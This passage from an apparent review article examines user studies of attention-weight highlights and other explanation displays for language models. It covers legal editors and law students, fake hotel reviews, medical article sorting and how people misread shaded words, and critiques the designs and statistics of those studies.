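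Selecting only correct cases also causes problems in automatic tests. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines scores for the reasoning that language models write before answering. It derives conditions under which scoring only correct answers would reverse the ranking of two models, and recommends that evaluators report which cases they scored.

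### What to compare the display with

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews. The heat map shaded the ten words with the largest weights in a linear classifier that was 87% accurate. The study did not use attention weights, but it shows how much the comparison condition matters.

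| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 51.1% |
| Text and the model's prediction | 61.9% |
| Text, prediction and heat map | 72.5% |

Researchers need a plain-text condition to tell whether people need any help. In this study they did, since their guesses with plain text were close to chance. The full display improved on plain text by 21.4 percentage points, but people made half of that gain when they saw only the prediction. Comparing only the full display with plain text would therefore overstate the effect of the heat map. A study that shows highlights next to a predicted label also needs a condition with the label and no highlights.

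Comparing real highlighting with random highlighting tests whether it matters which words the display marks. Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of cases in which participants followed the model's prediction. Trust was 78.7% with the real heat map and 73.4% with a random one, and even the random heat map raised trust significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. Without the random baseline, the whole increase would have looked like a response to the model's weights. The baseline should not mostly colour words such as "the" and "of", because participants may then see that it is nonsense, which makes it too easy to beat.

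A study can support a claim about attention in particular only if it compares attention with another attribution method, such as LIME or SHAP. If attention highlights beat plain text and random highlights, they contain something useful, but gradient highlights might have worked better. Both displays should use the same colours and mark about the same number of words, or participants may be reacting to the visual design.

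### Why 1,000 ratings can be worth 25

Suppose five people each rate 200 displays. One dislikes coloured text and gives nearly everything a 2, while another is generous and gives nearly everything a 4. After each person's first few ratings, further ratings add little information because they mostly repeat that person's general opinion of such displays. Treating all 1,000 ratings as independent observations would therefore make the margin of error far too small.

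A standard formula estimates how many independent ratings the data are worth:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of ratings, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If five people give 200 ratings each (N = 1,000, m = 200) and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is about 25. Collecting another 1,000 ratings from the same five people would barely change it. If 100 people gave ten ratings each instead, it would be about 357.

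The formula applies to an average rating, or to a comparison in which different people see different displays. If each person rates both displays, subtracting one of their averages from the other cancels out their general tendency to rate high or low. But the study still has only five people's preferences, and if all five are computer scientists, more ratings from them will not show what doctors would prefer. Similarly, many ratings of the same three reviews reveal little about other reviews.

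Researchers can deal with this by resampling whole participants and texts when they calculate margins of error, or by using a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between participants separately from the effect of the display. Neither method makes up for having very few participants.

### Hase and Bansal's prediction tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The new inputs had no explanations, because an explanation can give away the model's output.

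In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the output for an edited version. They then tried again with an explanation of the original prediction. One input was a review that described a film as one that "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model classified it as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes. LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, which correctly suggested that the prediction would not change.

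Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so participants could not succeed by working out the true label. Half of the edits to the inputs changed the model's prediction. The 32 participants were all undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and a table of personal data used to predict income.

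On the film reviews, average accuracy before the explanations was 62.7%. The five explanation methods changed it by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, none of them significantly. The margins of error, calculated by resampling both participants and items, were about 10 points or more, so a useful gain is still possible. LIME improved accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, and explanations that showed a similar known example improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points across both kinds of data. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants always did the round without explanations first, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

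Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. For the film reviews, the estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to 5 ranged from −2.9 to +5.2 points, which does not rule out a modest relationship. None of the five methods displayed attention weights, and the text model was a bidirectional LSTM, so researchers could use the study's design to test attention displays, but its results do not show how well such displays work.

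Participants in such a test may fail because 16 examples are hard to remember. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore alternated two explained examples with one unexplained test. They also asked participants to edit hotel reviews to lower the model's confidence in its prediction, a task that can reveal partial understanding. With BERT, highlights from LIME and integrated gradients did not help participants lower the model's confidence in the unexplained tests. Word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help, so the task was not simply too difficult.

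If an explanation helps people predict a model's output, that does not prove the explanation is faithful. *ALMANACS* (2023) points out that if a model is usually right, an explanation of the correct answer can help people predict its output without containing anything about its internal workings. Hong and Roth (2026) give the same warning in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. When 28 people read GPT-4's written explanations of its own answers, their confidence in predicting its next answer rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

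Some researchers now use a language model in place of participants, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), but these tests cannot replace a user study. Hong and Roth's language-model judge agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such judges can bypass the explanation.

### When trust and performance came apart

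In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested 136 people in nine conditions. Each participant saw eight questions about short passages, with answers that the researchers attributed to an AI, and had to decide whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were correct, but participants did not know the proportion.

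Five of the conditions used the same set of questions. Two of these showed highlights computed from BERT-large, one using integrated gradients and the other using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. A third showed words that people had highlighted to explain their own answers. A fourth marked only the answer in the passage, and the fifth had no highlights.

| Highlights | Correct decisions |
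|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Human | 71.9% |
| Answer only | 71.7% |

Participants rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlights. The gap with integrated gradients was 1.2 points out of 5, yet participants' accuracy in the table was highest with integrated gradients. The differences in accuracy were not significant, so this ranking may be due to chance, but the human highlights did not improve accuracy to match their higher ratings. Accuracy also did not differ significantly among the other four conditions, which compared written explanations with no explanation.

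Among the 106 participants who saw some kind of explanation or highlight, those who trusted the AI more made fewer correct decisions (a correlation of −0.38). Perceived helpfulness was also negatively correlated with correct decisions (−0.26). Part of the reason is that people across all nine conditions accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones. Pafla and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may encourage people to accept it.

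The negative correlations also depend on the design. Since half of the answers were wrong, anyone who trusted all of them would have scored 50%. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same person would have scored 95%, and the correlation could have been positive. The study therefore shows that ratings of trust or of how helpful an explanation is are a poor substitute for measuring performance, but not that trust or helpful explanations generally make people perform worse.

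Pafla and colleagues tested gradient-based methods instead of attention weights, partly because researchers dispute whether attention is reliable, and followed Bastings and Filippova's recommendation. They acknowledge that their study, with about 15 people per condition, was too small to detect the slight effects on performance that earlier research had led them to expect.

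## Do attention highlights make people faster or more accurate?

Attention highlights have made people faster at some work with long legal documents, but researchers have not shown that they make people more accurate than plain text does. The speed gains came from highlights produced by a recurrent network. Two transformer studies, Bhan and colleagues' and *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, compared attention only with other kinds of highlights, so they don't show whether a transformer's attention helps people at all. All these studies used background colour rather than the brightness or bars that Carvallo and colleagues tested.

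### Two editors checking summaries

Norkute and colleagues tested attention highlights at Thomson Reuters, whose editors write short summaries of the allegations in new court cases. A pointer-generator network, a recurrent model that writes one word at a time and can copy words from the source, now drafts each summary. The team had trained it on 800,000 court cases. An editor with legal training then checks the draft against the court document, which can be 100 pages long, and corrects it.

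The highlights showed which words the model had attended to while writing the draft. The software also shaded each page's entry in an index by the page's average attention, so editors could jump to the darkest ones.

Only two editors took part, both with more than ten years' experience of the editing software. Each edited 11 drafts with attention highlights and 11 without. Each draft had highlights for one editor but not the other, and only one editor started with the highlights. The median editing time was 82.9 seconds with highlights and 148.0 seconds without (one-sided p = 0.0018). The median time saved per draft was 37%.

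Three weeks later, the same editors tried highlights based on wording instead of attention. These marked the sentences in the court document that overlapped most with the draft. The highlights saved almost no time. The median was 117.9 seconds with them and 119.5 seconds without. The table gives each editor's median time in seconds.

| | Editor 1 | Editor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, attention highlights | 73.3 | 83.5 |
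| Round 1, no highlights | 131.7 | 170.7 |
| Round 2, overlap highlights | 117.0 | 129.5 |
| Round 2, no highlights | 72.2 | 128.0 |

Editor 1's median time without any highlights fell from 131.7 seconds in the first round to 72.2 in the second, slightly faster than with attention highlights. The cases in the two rounds were about equally long, averaging 16.6 and 15.2 pages. So practice, easier cases or better drafts can change an editor's speed by as much as the highlights appeared to.

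Exchanging the cases in the first round partly guards against this. Both sets of cases took less time with highlights, so an easy set cannot explain both editors' gains. But the size of the effect is still very uncertain, and the p-value is based on only 22 cases and supports a conclusion only about these two editors.

Norkute and colleagues suggest that attention highlights worked better than overlap highlights partly because they were closer to the model's own decision-making. But the displays also differed in other ways. Attention coloured words throughout the document in many shades, while the overlap method marked a few sentences in one shade. The editors said they spent time checking whether the overlap method had marked the right sentences. The team also did not time the two displays against each other in the same round.

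The team also did not measure the quality of the edited summaries, so some of the time saved may have come from less checking. Both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries when attention highlights were available. One saw no highlighted injuries in a case and felt confident that there were none, because the light blue highlighting would have marked them. But if the model had overlooked an injury, it could have been missing from both the draft and the highlights.

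### A larger test with law students

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model and highlights on 206 students from nine American law schools. It randomly assigned each student to see the legal documents with no assistance, with the model's one-sentence summary, with attention highlights, or with both.

Every student read the same three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They concerned racial discrimination at work, fraud in a property company and an attempt to collect a debt that the defendant did not own. The students answered 20 multiple-choice questions, such as which state a company's address for service was in. The questions stayed on screen beside the complaint, so students could search it for the answers. They had no time limit, and each received $20 regardless of speed or accuracy.

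Students with highlights alone took 941 seconds on average, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds with no assistance (p < 0.01). The summary alone made no difference. Students with both were slower than those with highlights alone, though the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.1).

Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. An equivalence test of the best and worst groups ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 7 percentage points, but a smaller loss of accuracy is still possible. Students with highlights were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of a complaint, and their explanations of whether the plaintiff should win were about as long.

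This is much better evidence of a speed gain than two editors could provide, but it has limits. Nielsen and colleagues registered the study in advance without predicting which group would be faster, and chose the pairwise tests of speed afterwards. With six pairs of groups, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below about 0.008, while the t-test they ran as a check gave 0.01. They also selected their complaints from the 58 out of 100 for which two lawyers had both rated the model's summary ready to publish, so the result does not show what happens when the model has misread a document.

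The study also had no group with random highlights, so it cannot show how much of the gain depended on which words the model attended to. Even random highlights might help readers find their place in a long document.

The students who gained most never saw the summary that the attention weights came from, so the highlights served them only as a reading aid. Their gain is good evidence that attention can mark useful text, but it doesn't show whether attention can explain a prediction.

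### How did the highlights save time?

To test whether the highlights led students straight to the answers, Nielsen and colleagues looked at questions whose correct answer lay in highlighted text. Students with highlights did no better on these questions than students without them, and the two groups also chose similar wrong answers.

This test is weaker than it looks because students had the complaint in front of them and no time limit. They could find most answers with or without help, so better guidance would mainly affect their speed. A more informative test would compare the time saved on questions whose answers were highlighted with the time saved on questions whose answers were not. The software recorded when students answered each question, but the published analysis compares only their answers.

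Another possible explanation is that overconfident students stopped searching sooner. The team asked 68 of the students how well they thought they had done and found no significant difference between groups. With only about 17 students per group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Data on where students spent their time seem at first to count against the idea that highlights guided the search. In a 2023 paper, Nielsen and colleagues used a second-by-second record of the lines on each student's screen in the same experiment to calculate the share of reading time that each part of a complaint received. The distributions with and without highlights did not differ significantly for any of the three complaints (p = 0.3 to 0.5), and neither followed the attention scores closely.

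But the 2023 paper compares two conditions that both included the summary. It therefore presumably covers only about half of the 206 students and leaves out the fastest group, which had highlights alone. The measure is also coarse, because it shows which lines a student could see but not which words the student read. Highlights could speed up the search within a screen without changing the share of time students spent on each part of the document.

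The 2023 analysis found one change in how students read. Those with highlights moved through the fraud complaint at a more uniform pace (p < 0.0001). The test statistic was about 30 million, far larger than 206 people could produce, so the test must have treated individual moments of reading as independent observations. This makes the p-value far too small. The result held when the team left out each student in turn, so no single student caused it, but it appeared in only one complaint.

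### Predicting the outcome of a legal case

Attention highlights did not produce a similar gain when people had to make a legal decision. The idea behind the test came from *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication* (Branting, Yeh and colleagues, 2017). Officials who decide routine cases, such as benefit claims, have to pick out a few important facts from long records. The researchers expected that highlighting the most predictive text would help officials decide faster and more accurately, even when they disagreed with the model's prediction.

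Their model was a hierarchical attention network, the same recurrent type as Serrano and Smith's main model. In one veteran's appeal, the software used blue for the sentence that received 74% of the attention and yellow for the next, which received 9%. The team judged the blue sentence highly relevant to the outcome.

The model predicted the outcome of disputes over internet domain names with 94.4% accuracy, but always predicting that the name would be transferred to the person who complained would have been right about 91% of the time. On the rarer outcome, the model's F1 score was only 0.64. If a model learns mostly what typical cases look like, its highlights may be least useful in the unusual cases where an official most needs help.

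*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) reports an evaluation with 61 people in which attention highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of participants' decisions.

The highlights may still have had an effect that the study failed to detect. Dividing 61 people evenly into two groups would have given the team an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large, and smaller differences would often have been missed. Having each person work both with and without highlights would have made the study more sensitive. Still, the result does not support the hope that an accurate classifier's attention will automatically help people decide.

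The same article describes a second approach that gives readers more information than an attention highlight, which shows only where to look. People annotate a sample of past decisions, and software then searches other cases for similar text. In domain-name disputes, the annotations identify the legal issue a passage concerns, such as bad faith, and the type of fact it contains, such as ownership of a trademark. They also record whether the finding is positive or negative.

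### Signed and unsigned highlights

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan tested whether this missing direction helps people tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants recruited online each judged 20 reviews and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The reviews came from a set of 800 genuine ones from TripAdvisor and 800 fake ones by people who had only imagined a stay.

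The experiment most relevant to direction used highlights from a linear classifier with 86.3% accuracy. This kind of model gives every word a fixed score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and adds up the scores. The researchers coloured the ten words with the largest scores in each review, using blue for unsigned highlights and green or red for signed ones. Both versions used the same model and highlighted the same words, so the comparison isolates the effect of showing direction.

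Each condition had 80 participants, who all first completed a tutorial with guidelines and ten example reviews. Participants who received no further assistance judged about 60% of the reviews correctly. Unsigned highlights made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Signed highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, significantly higher than with no further assistance or with unsigned highlights (both p < 0.001).

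One of the reviews shows why the colours mattered. Its red words were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and its green words were "on", "that" and "very". The model correctly predicted that the review was fake, and a participant could guess the same by counting seven red words and three green ones. If all ten words were blue, the participant would have to know that fake reviews tend to name the city. Few people know that, and even fewer would guess what "be" or "on" suggests.

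Signed highlights may therefore help mainly by revealing the model's answer, which would explain why adding the predicted label to them produced no further significant gain. But participants did not always follow the colours. The model was right about 86% of the time, so people who always agreed with it would have scored much higher than 70%. Only 26 of the 320 participants who had signed highlights, with or without other assistance, were more accurate than the model on the 20 reviews they were given.

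The blue highlights behind the p-value of 0.67 came from a linear model, not from attention weights. The result is still relevant because attention highlights are also unsigned and would have the same problem in this task. A reader may see which words matter and still not know what to conclude from them.

### BERT's attention against LIME

In another experiment, Lai, Liu and Tan compared the linear model's signed highlights with two kinds of highlights for BERT, which classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. One showed the usual averaged [CLS] attention, and the other showed LIME's positive and negative scores.

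The researchers tested three kinds of highlights, each with and without a tutorial, and assigned 80 people to each of the six conditions. Participants were most accurate with the linear model's highlights, less accurate with LIME and least accurate with attention. All these differences were significant (p < 0.001). The kind of highlight accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy and the tutorial for about 5%.

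Lai, Liu and Tan take the poor result for attention as further evidence that signed highlights are important. Their earlier experiment makes this plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The LIME highlights were red and green while the attention highlights were blue, and the two methods also marked different words. Either difference could have caused the gap in results.

People did significantly better with the linear model's highlights than with LIME's, even though BERT, which LIME was explaining, was the more accurate classifier. Both displays used colour to show the direction of each word's influence, so the difference suggests that the choice of words can also affect performance. Attention may have done worse partly because it highlighted less useful words.

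Showing LIME's words in blue would test whether people did better with LIME because it shows direction or because it chooses more useful words. If they did as badly with blue LIME as with attention, direction would explain the gap.

The experiment also had no condition without highlights. It shows that BERT's attention was less helpful than LIME for this task, but not whether attention was better or worse than no highlights. Comparing its results with those of unassisted participants in the other experiments would be risky, because the researchers did not randomly assign people across experiments.

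### Attention against LIME, SHAP and random colours

Bhan and colleagues removed the difference in colours by showing only positive scores, all in shades of blue. They compared attention with LIME, SHAP and a display that gave each word a random score.

The researchers trained DistilBERT separately for three tasks. In one, participants decided whether a film review was positive or negative. In the other two, they read a text about a film and chose between horror and comedy or between action and drama. Everyone labelled 100 texts, each with one of the four displays chosen at random. All the participants worked at the same data science consulting firm. Only those judging genres were told that the colours might be useful and that they should balance speed with accuracy.

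| | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (sentiment), time | 10.52 s | 10.83 s | 10.74 s | 11.21 s |
| Experiment 2 (genre), time | 9.13 s | 8.72 s | 8.74 s | 8.79 s |
| Experiment 3 (genre), time | 10.85 s | 11.25 s | 11.66 s | 12.28 s |
| Experiment 1 (sentiment), accuracy | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Experiment 2 (genre), accuracy | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
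| Experiment 3 (genre), accuracy | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

Participants took 6% less time with attention highlights than with random colours in Experiment 1 and 12% less in Experiment 3, and both differences were statistically significant. In Experiment 2, attention was the slowest display, 4% slower than random colours. The significance tests were one-sided, for time savings only, so they could not have detected a real slowdown.

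Bhan and colleagues also write that attention significantly improved accuracy. Average accuracy was 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher with attention than with random colours, but the significance tests they report compare only times. They describe attention, LIME and SHAP as statistically similar, but they tested each method against random colours and not against the others, so the results are compatible with similar performance but do not demonstrate it.

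The paper is inconsistent on several details. Its description of the method gives 50 participants for the first experiment and 25 for each of the others, but its results section gives 100 and 50. The two sections also differ on which genre task was Experiment 2 and which was Experiment 3. One passage reports a significant saving for SHAP in Experiment 3, while another names LIME as the method that shared attention's advantage. These inconsistencies don't change the averages in the table, but they make it hard to judge the margins of error or tell which pair of genres produced the 12% saving.

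### Does faster labelling mean that attention explains the model?

Bhan and colleagues assume that a method explains a prediction well to the extent that it helps people label the text quickly and correctly. Their conclusion that attention contains rich information for explaining transformer classifiers depends on two separate inferences.

The time savings in two of the three experiments support the idea that attention marked words relevant to the correct label, though random colours can be a weak baseline. The experiments had no plain-text condition, so they can't show whether attention helped people or only hindered them less than random colours did. If participants had needed 10 seconds for plain text in Experiment 1, for example, all four displays would have slowed them down, attention by 0.5 seconds and random colours by 1.2.

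Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test, the experiments show that the attention weights identified words useful for the task. They do not establish the second inference, that DistilBERT relied on the words that helped people.

Bhan and colleagues also used only texts that DistilBERT had classified correctly, so their results cannot show whether useful highlights were also faithful to the model. If attention highlights saved just as much time on misclassified texts, that would be a reason to doubt that they showed what caused the model's errors.

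The researchers also claim that explanations are better when the classifier is more confident. In two of the three experiments, participants responded faster to texts on which DistilBERT gave the correct class a higher probability. But this analysis combined all four displays, including the random one, so it cannot show that the highlights caused the difference. A simpler explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that some texts are easy for both people and models to classify. When the researchers modelled accuracy separately for attention and random colours, the advantage of attention did tend to be larger at high probabilities, although it often faded at the very highest.

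### Does the type of task account for the split?

The two clear gains over plain text came when people had to find or check information in a document, while the studies by Branting's team and by Lai, Liu and Tan asked people to judge which class a text belonged to. This pattern makes sense because someone looking for a company's address only needs to reach the right passage and can then confirm the answer by reading it. A misplaced highlight wastes only a few seconds. Someone judging whether a review is fake also needs to know which answer a highlighted word supports, and rereading may not help.

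Bhan and colleagues' results do not fit this division neatly. Their participants judged classes with unsigned highlights and were still faster than with random colours in two experiments. Film reviews may be an exception because readers already know that "dull" is negative without a colour to mark it. On this view, highlights help when readers can interpret the highlighted words, and the type of task matters only because facts in a document are usually easy to interpret. That would explain why blue highlights did not help on hotel reviews, but not why attention highlights did not save time in one of the two genre experiments, where words like "ghost" or "hilarious" should also have been easy to interpret.

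The studies also differ in too many other ways to settle the question. The legal documents in which highlights saved time were long, whereas the film reviews had only 32 to 50 words, which left little to search. The models behind those time savings wrote summaries, which forces them to attend to the main facts of a case, while a classifier may need only a few words. Highlights saved the law students time without improving their accuracy. Blue highlights might also have made the participants who read hotel reviews faster, but Lai, Liu and Tan based their conclusions on accuracy alone.

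The law students' experiment contains both kinds of task, so it could provide a fairer comparison, with the same documents, readers and model for each. After answering factual questions on each complaint, students rated whether the plaintiff should win. Highlights did not change these ratings, but the ratings had no correct answer, so their accuracy could not be measured. The software also recorded how long each response took. If the highlights saved time on the factual questions but not on the ratings, the type of task would be a much more convincing explanation than it is now.

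## Which ways of drawing attention do people prefer, and which do they read correctly?

Five medical experts compared three ways of drawing a transformer's attention weights and found background colour and text brightness more helpful than bars. Other experiments, with far more participants, tested how people read importance highlights in general. Word length affected how important a shaded word seemed, and using bars instead removed that error.

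### Five medical experts and four displays

Carvallo and colleagues ran their study on Epistemonikos, a database that physicians use to find medical research. The task was to sort articles by study design: systematic review, broad synthesis, randomised trial, non-randomised trial or excluded. They trained three models on about 400,000 documents and chose XLNet because it classified best. Its average F1 score was 0.97, against 0.88 for BERT and 0.84 for BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT.

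Five medical experts from different specialties each labelled 200 articles. A browser extension showed them the abstract with the model's predicted label and its probability. The abstract appeared in one of four forms:

- plain text
- a darker background for words with more attention
- darker letters for words with more attention
- a horizontal bar under each word, with its length proportional to the attention

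All three highlighted versions used the last layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, as the score. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had each been.

Bars did worst for every type of article. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. For broad syntheses, background colour averaged 2.32, brightness 2.12 and bars 1.57. For randomised trials, brightness averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62. For non-randomised trials, background colour averaged 2.09, brightness 2.03 and bars 1.63.

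All these averages are below 3, the middle of the scale, while the predicted probability averaged above 4 in every display. Experts can use a probability directly to judge how far to trust the label, but they have to work out what a highlighted word implies. The model was also so accurate that the highlights may have added little. The two legal editors at Thomson Reuters said they trusted summaries that came with attention highlights, so the poor ratings may not apply to other kinds of work. The ratings also don't show that attention was the wrong score to display, because the study did not include random highlights or another attribution method.

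The 1,000 ratings come from only five experts. A two-sided sign test, which counts how many people favour each option, would give p = 0.0625 even if all five preferred background colour to bars, because five people choosing at random would all agree one time in 16. Carvallo and colleagues report significant differences, but these come from analysing the individual ratings, so they mainly describe these five experts.

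In a second phase, the experts could choose their favourite display or turn the highlights off. Their choices would have been the most direct test of preference, but Carvallo and colleagues do not report how often the experts chose each option, so their claim that users preferred colour and brightness is based on the helpfulness ratings. They also report no effect on the experts' accuracy or speed, so the display with the best ratings may not have improved the experts' work.

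The experts also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Lower scores are better in every column except performance, which is how well the experts felt they had done.

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
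| Brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour had the lowest mental demand and effort, but plain text had the lowest frustration and the highest self-rated performance. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that the experts were used to plain text because Epistemonikos normally shows it. The experts had rated brightness nearly as helpful as background colour, but it did about as badly as bars on most of the scales. This may be because it fades the words with little attention, which people still have to read.

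These differences are very uncertain. The gap in mental demand between background colour and plain text was only 9 points, with standard deviations between 24 and 31. The 22-point gap in frustration between bars and plain text is more convincing.

### Why people may dislike the more precise display

Carvallo and colleagues had reason to expect bars to do well. They use the visualisation researcher Tamara Munzner's effectiveness principle, which is to show the most important information with the visual property people read most precisely. In experiments by Cleveland and McGill, people judged position and length more accurately than angle or area, and designers have long ranked colour below all of these.

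Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this ranking on 105 people recruited online in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*. Participants saw a single mark, such as a line or a coloured square, and estimated its value as a percentage of the maximum. The typical error, converted from the study's logarithmic scale, was about 11 percentage points for length, 15 for colour saturation and 21 for brightness. Random answers would have given about 27. Length did better partly because the frame around the mark gave participants something to measure it against. Still, bars should work better than colour for readers who want to know whether one word got 0.6 and another 0.4.

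An expert sorting articles by study design needs to notice words like "randomly assigned", and whether their score is 0.6 or 0.4 hardly matters. When Lee and colleagues showed marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one of them was different, length was only moderately effective, even though it shows values precisely.

The ranking also depends on how many values people have to take in. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, showed people two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and asked them to redraw the values from memory. The classic ranking did not hold even for two values, and the number of values affected performance about ten times as much as the way of drawing them. A medical abstract with a bar under every word can easily have 200 bars, far more than the eight tested. McColeman and colleagues also cite experiments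 in which people compared averages at least as well with colour as with position. Together, these experiments show that how precisely people read one value is a poor guide to which display will be most useful. None of them used text, so they do not show that colour is better for highlights.

People also read bars under words less precisely because each bar starts at a different place on the page. Lee and colleagues found that people compared marked points on two lines less accurately when the lines did not start level.

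Clutter is another possible reason for the low ratings. *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) describes preliminary experiments in which colour worked well and underlines looked busy, though this was the designers' own judgement. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), however, deaf and hard-of-hearing students found captions with underlined words about as easy to follow as captions with background colour (average ratings of 4.04 and 3.96), and found the underlines less distracting. But captions underline only a few chosen words, whereas the bar display puts a line of a different length under every word, so the experts may have disliked the number of marks more than their shape.

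### Making important words bigger

In *An empirical user-study of text-based nonverbal annotation systems for human-human conversations*, Kim and Yacef (2021) enlarged and darkened each word in proportion to its attention weight. They hoped this would take less mental effort to read than heat maps or coloured highlights. The weights came from a hierarchical attention network, a recurrent model they had trained to recognise whether a speaker was happy, sad, angry or neutral.

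The participants were 104 students, half of them in linguistics, from universities in four countries. They read short extracts from acted conversations and guessed the last speaker's emotion. One version of the transcript added descriptions of pauses and facial expressions, and another added both these descriptions and the attention scaling.

| Transcript | Correct guesses | Usability (out of 100) |
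|---|---|---|
| Words only | 61.7% | not rated |
| With descriptions | 67.3% | 68.1 |
| With descriptions and attention scaling | 65.7% | 58.6 |

Neither of the last two versions was significantly more accurate than the words alone. Comparing the two with each other is the fairest test of the scaling, because they differ only in the size and darkness of the words. The gap in accuracy is 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. The gap in usability is much larger. Kim and Yacef did not test that difference directly, but 104 people rated both versions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

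Some students thought the larger words were louder. One praised the scaled version because it "visually relays more information about relative pitch and volume", but it contained no such information. Others found the sizes arbitrary or disruptive to reading. Kim and Yacef called the scaling "a bad design".

The study adds evidence against showing attention through word size, at least in transcripts, where readers already associate large letters with a raised voice. It is weaker evidence against darkening letters without enlarging them, because the students always saw both changes together.

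### How people misread shaded words

A reader's judgement of a highlight should depend on its shade and not on irrelevant features of the word. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three studies. In the first, 50 people recruited online each saw 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red. They rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged sentiment.

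The shades were random rather than taken from a model, so a word's score had no connection with its length or meaning. Any consistent effect of those features on the ratings had to come from the readers. Schuff and colleagues looked for such effects with a mixed-effects model.

Shade had by far the largest influence on the ratings, so the highlights did get most of their message across. But five other features also had significant effects:

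- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured box, which may explain the rise but not the fall.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **The other shades.** Words got lower ratings when more of the other words in the sentence were darker.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if people were partly rating how important the word was to themselves.
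- **Practice.** Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

The participants' comments support some of these explanations. One person gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Another gave the word "Best" a 2 because it was lighter than the words around it.

The second study repeated the test with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. It confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice, but the effect of the other shades did not reappear. The effect of word length levelled off at about 15 letters, perhaps because German words are longer. Capital letters, the word's position in the sentence and its grammatical role now had an effect too.

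### Did bars or corrected shading help?

The third study replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a sentiment model. Sixty people each rated 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected shading. The bars were upright in a separate strip, so every word had the same space for its bar and readers could see where 0 and 1 were.

To correct the shading, Schuff and colleagues used the results of the first study to lighten, in small steps, the words they predicted people would overrate and darken those they predicted people would underrate. The table shows which features significantly affected the ratings with each display (p < 0.05).

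| Feature | Ordinary shading | Bars | Corrected shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | No | Yes |
| How common the word is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank among the other scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practice | No | Yes | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Sentence length | No | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | No | No | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | No | Yes |

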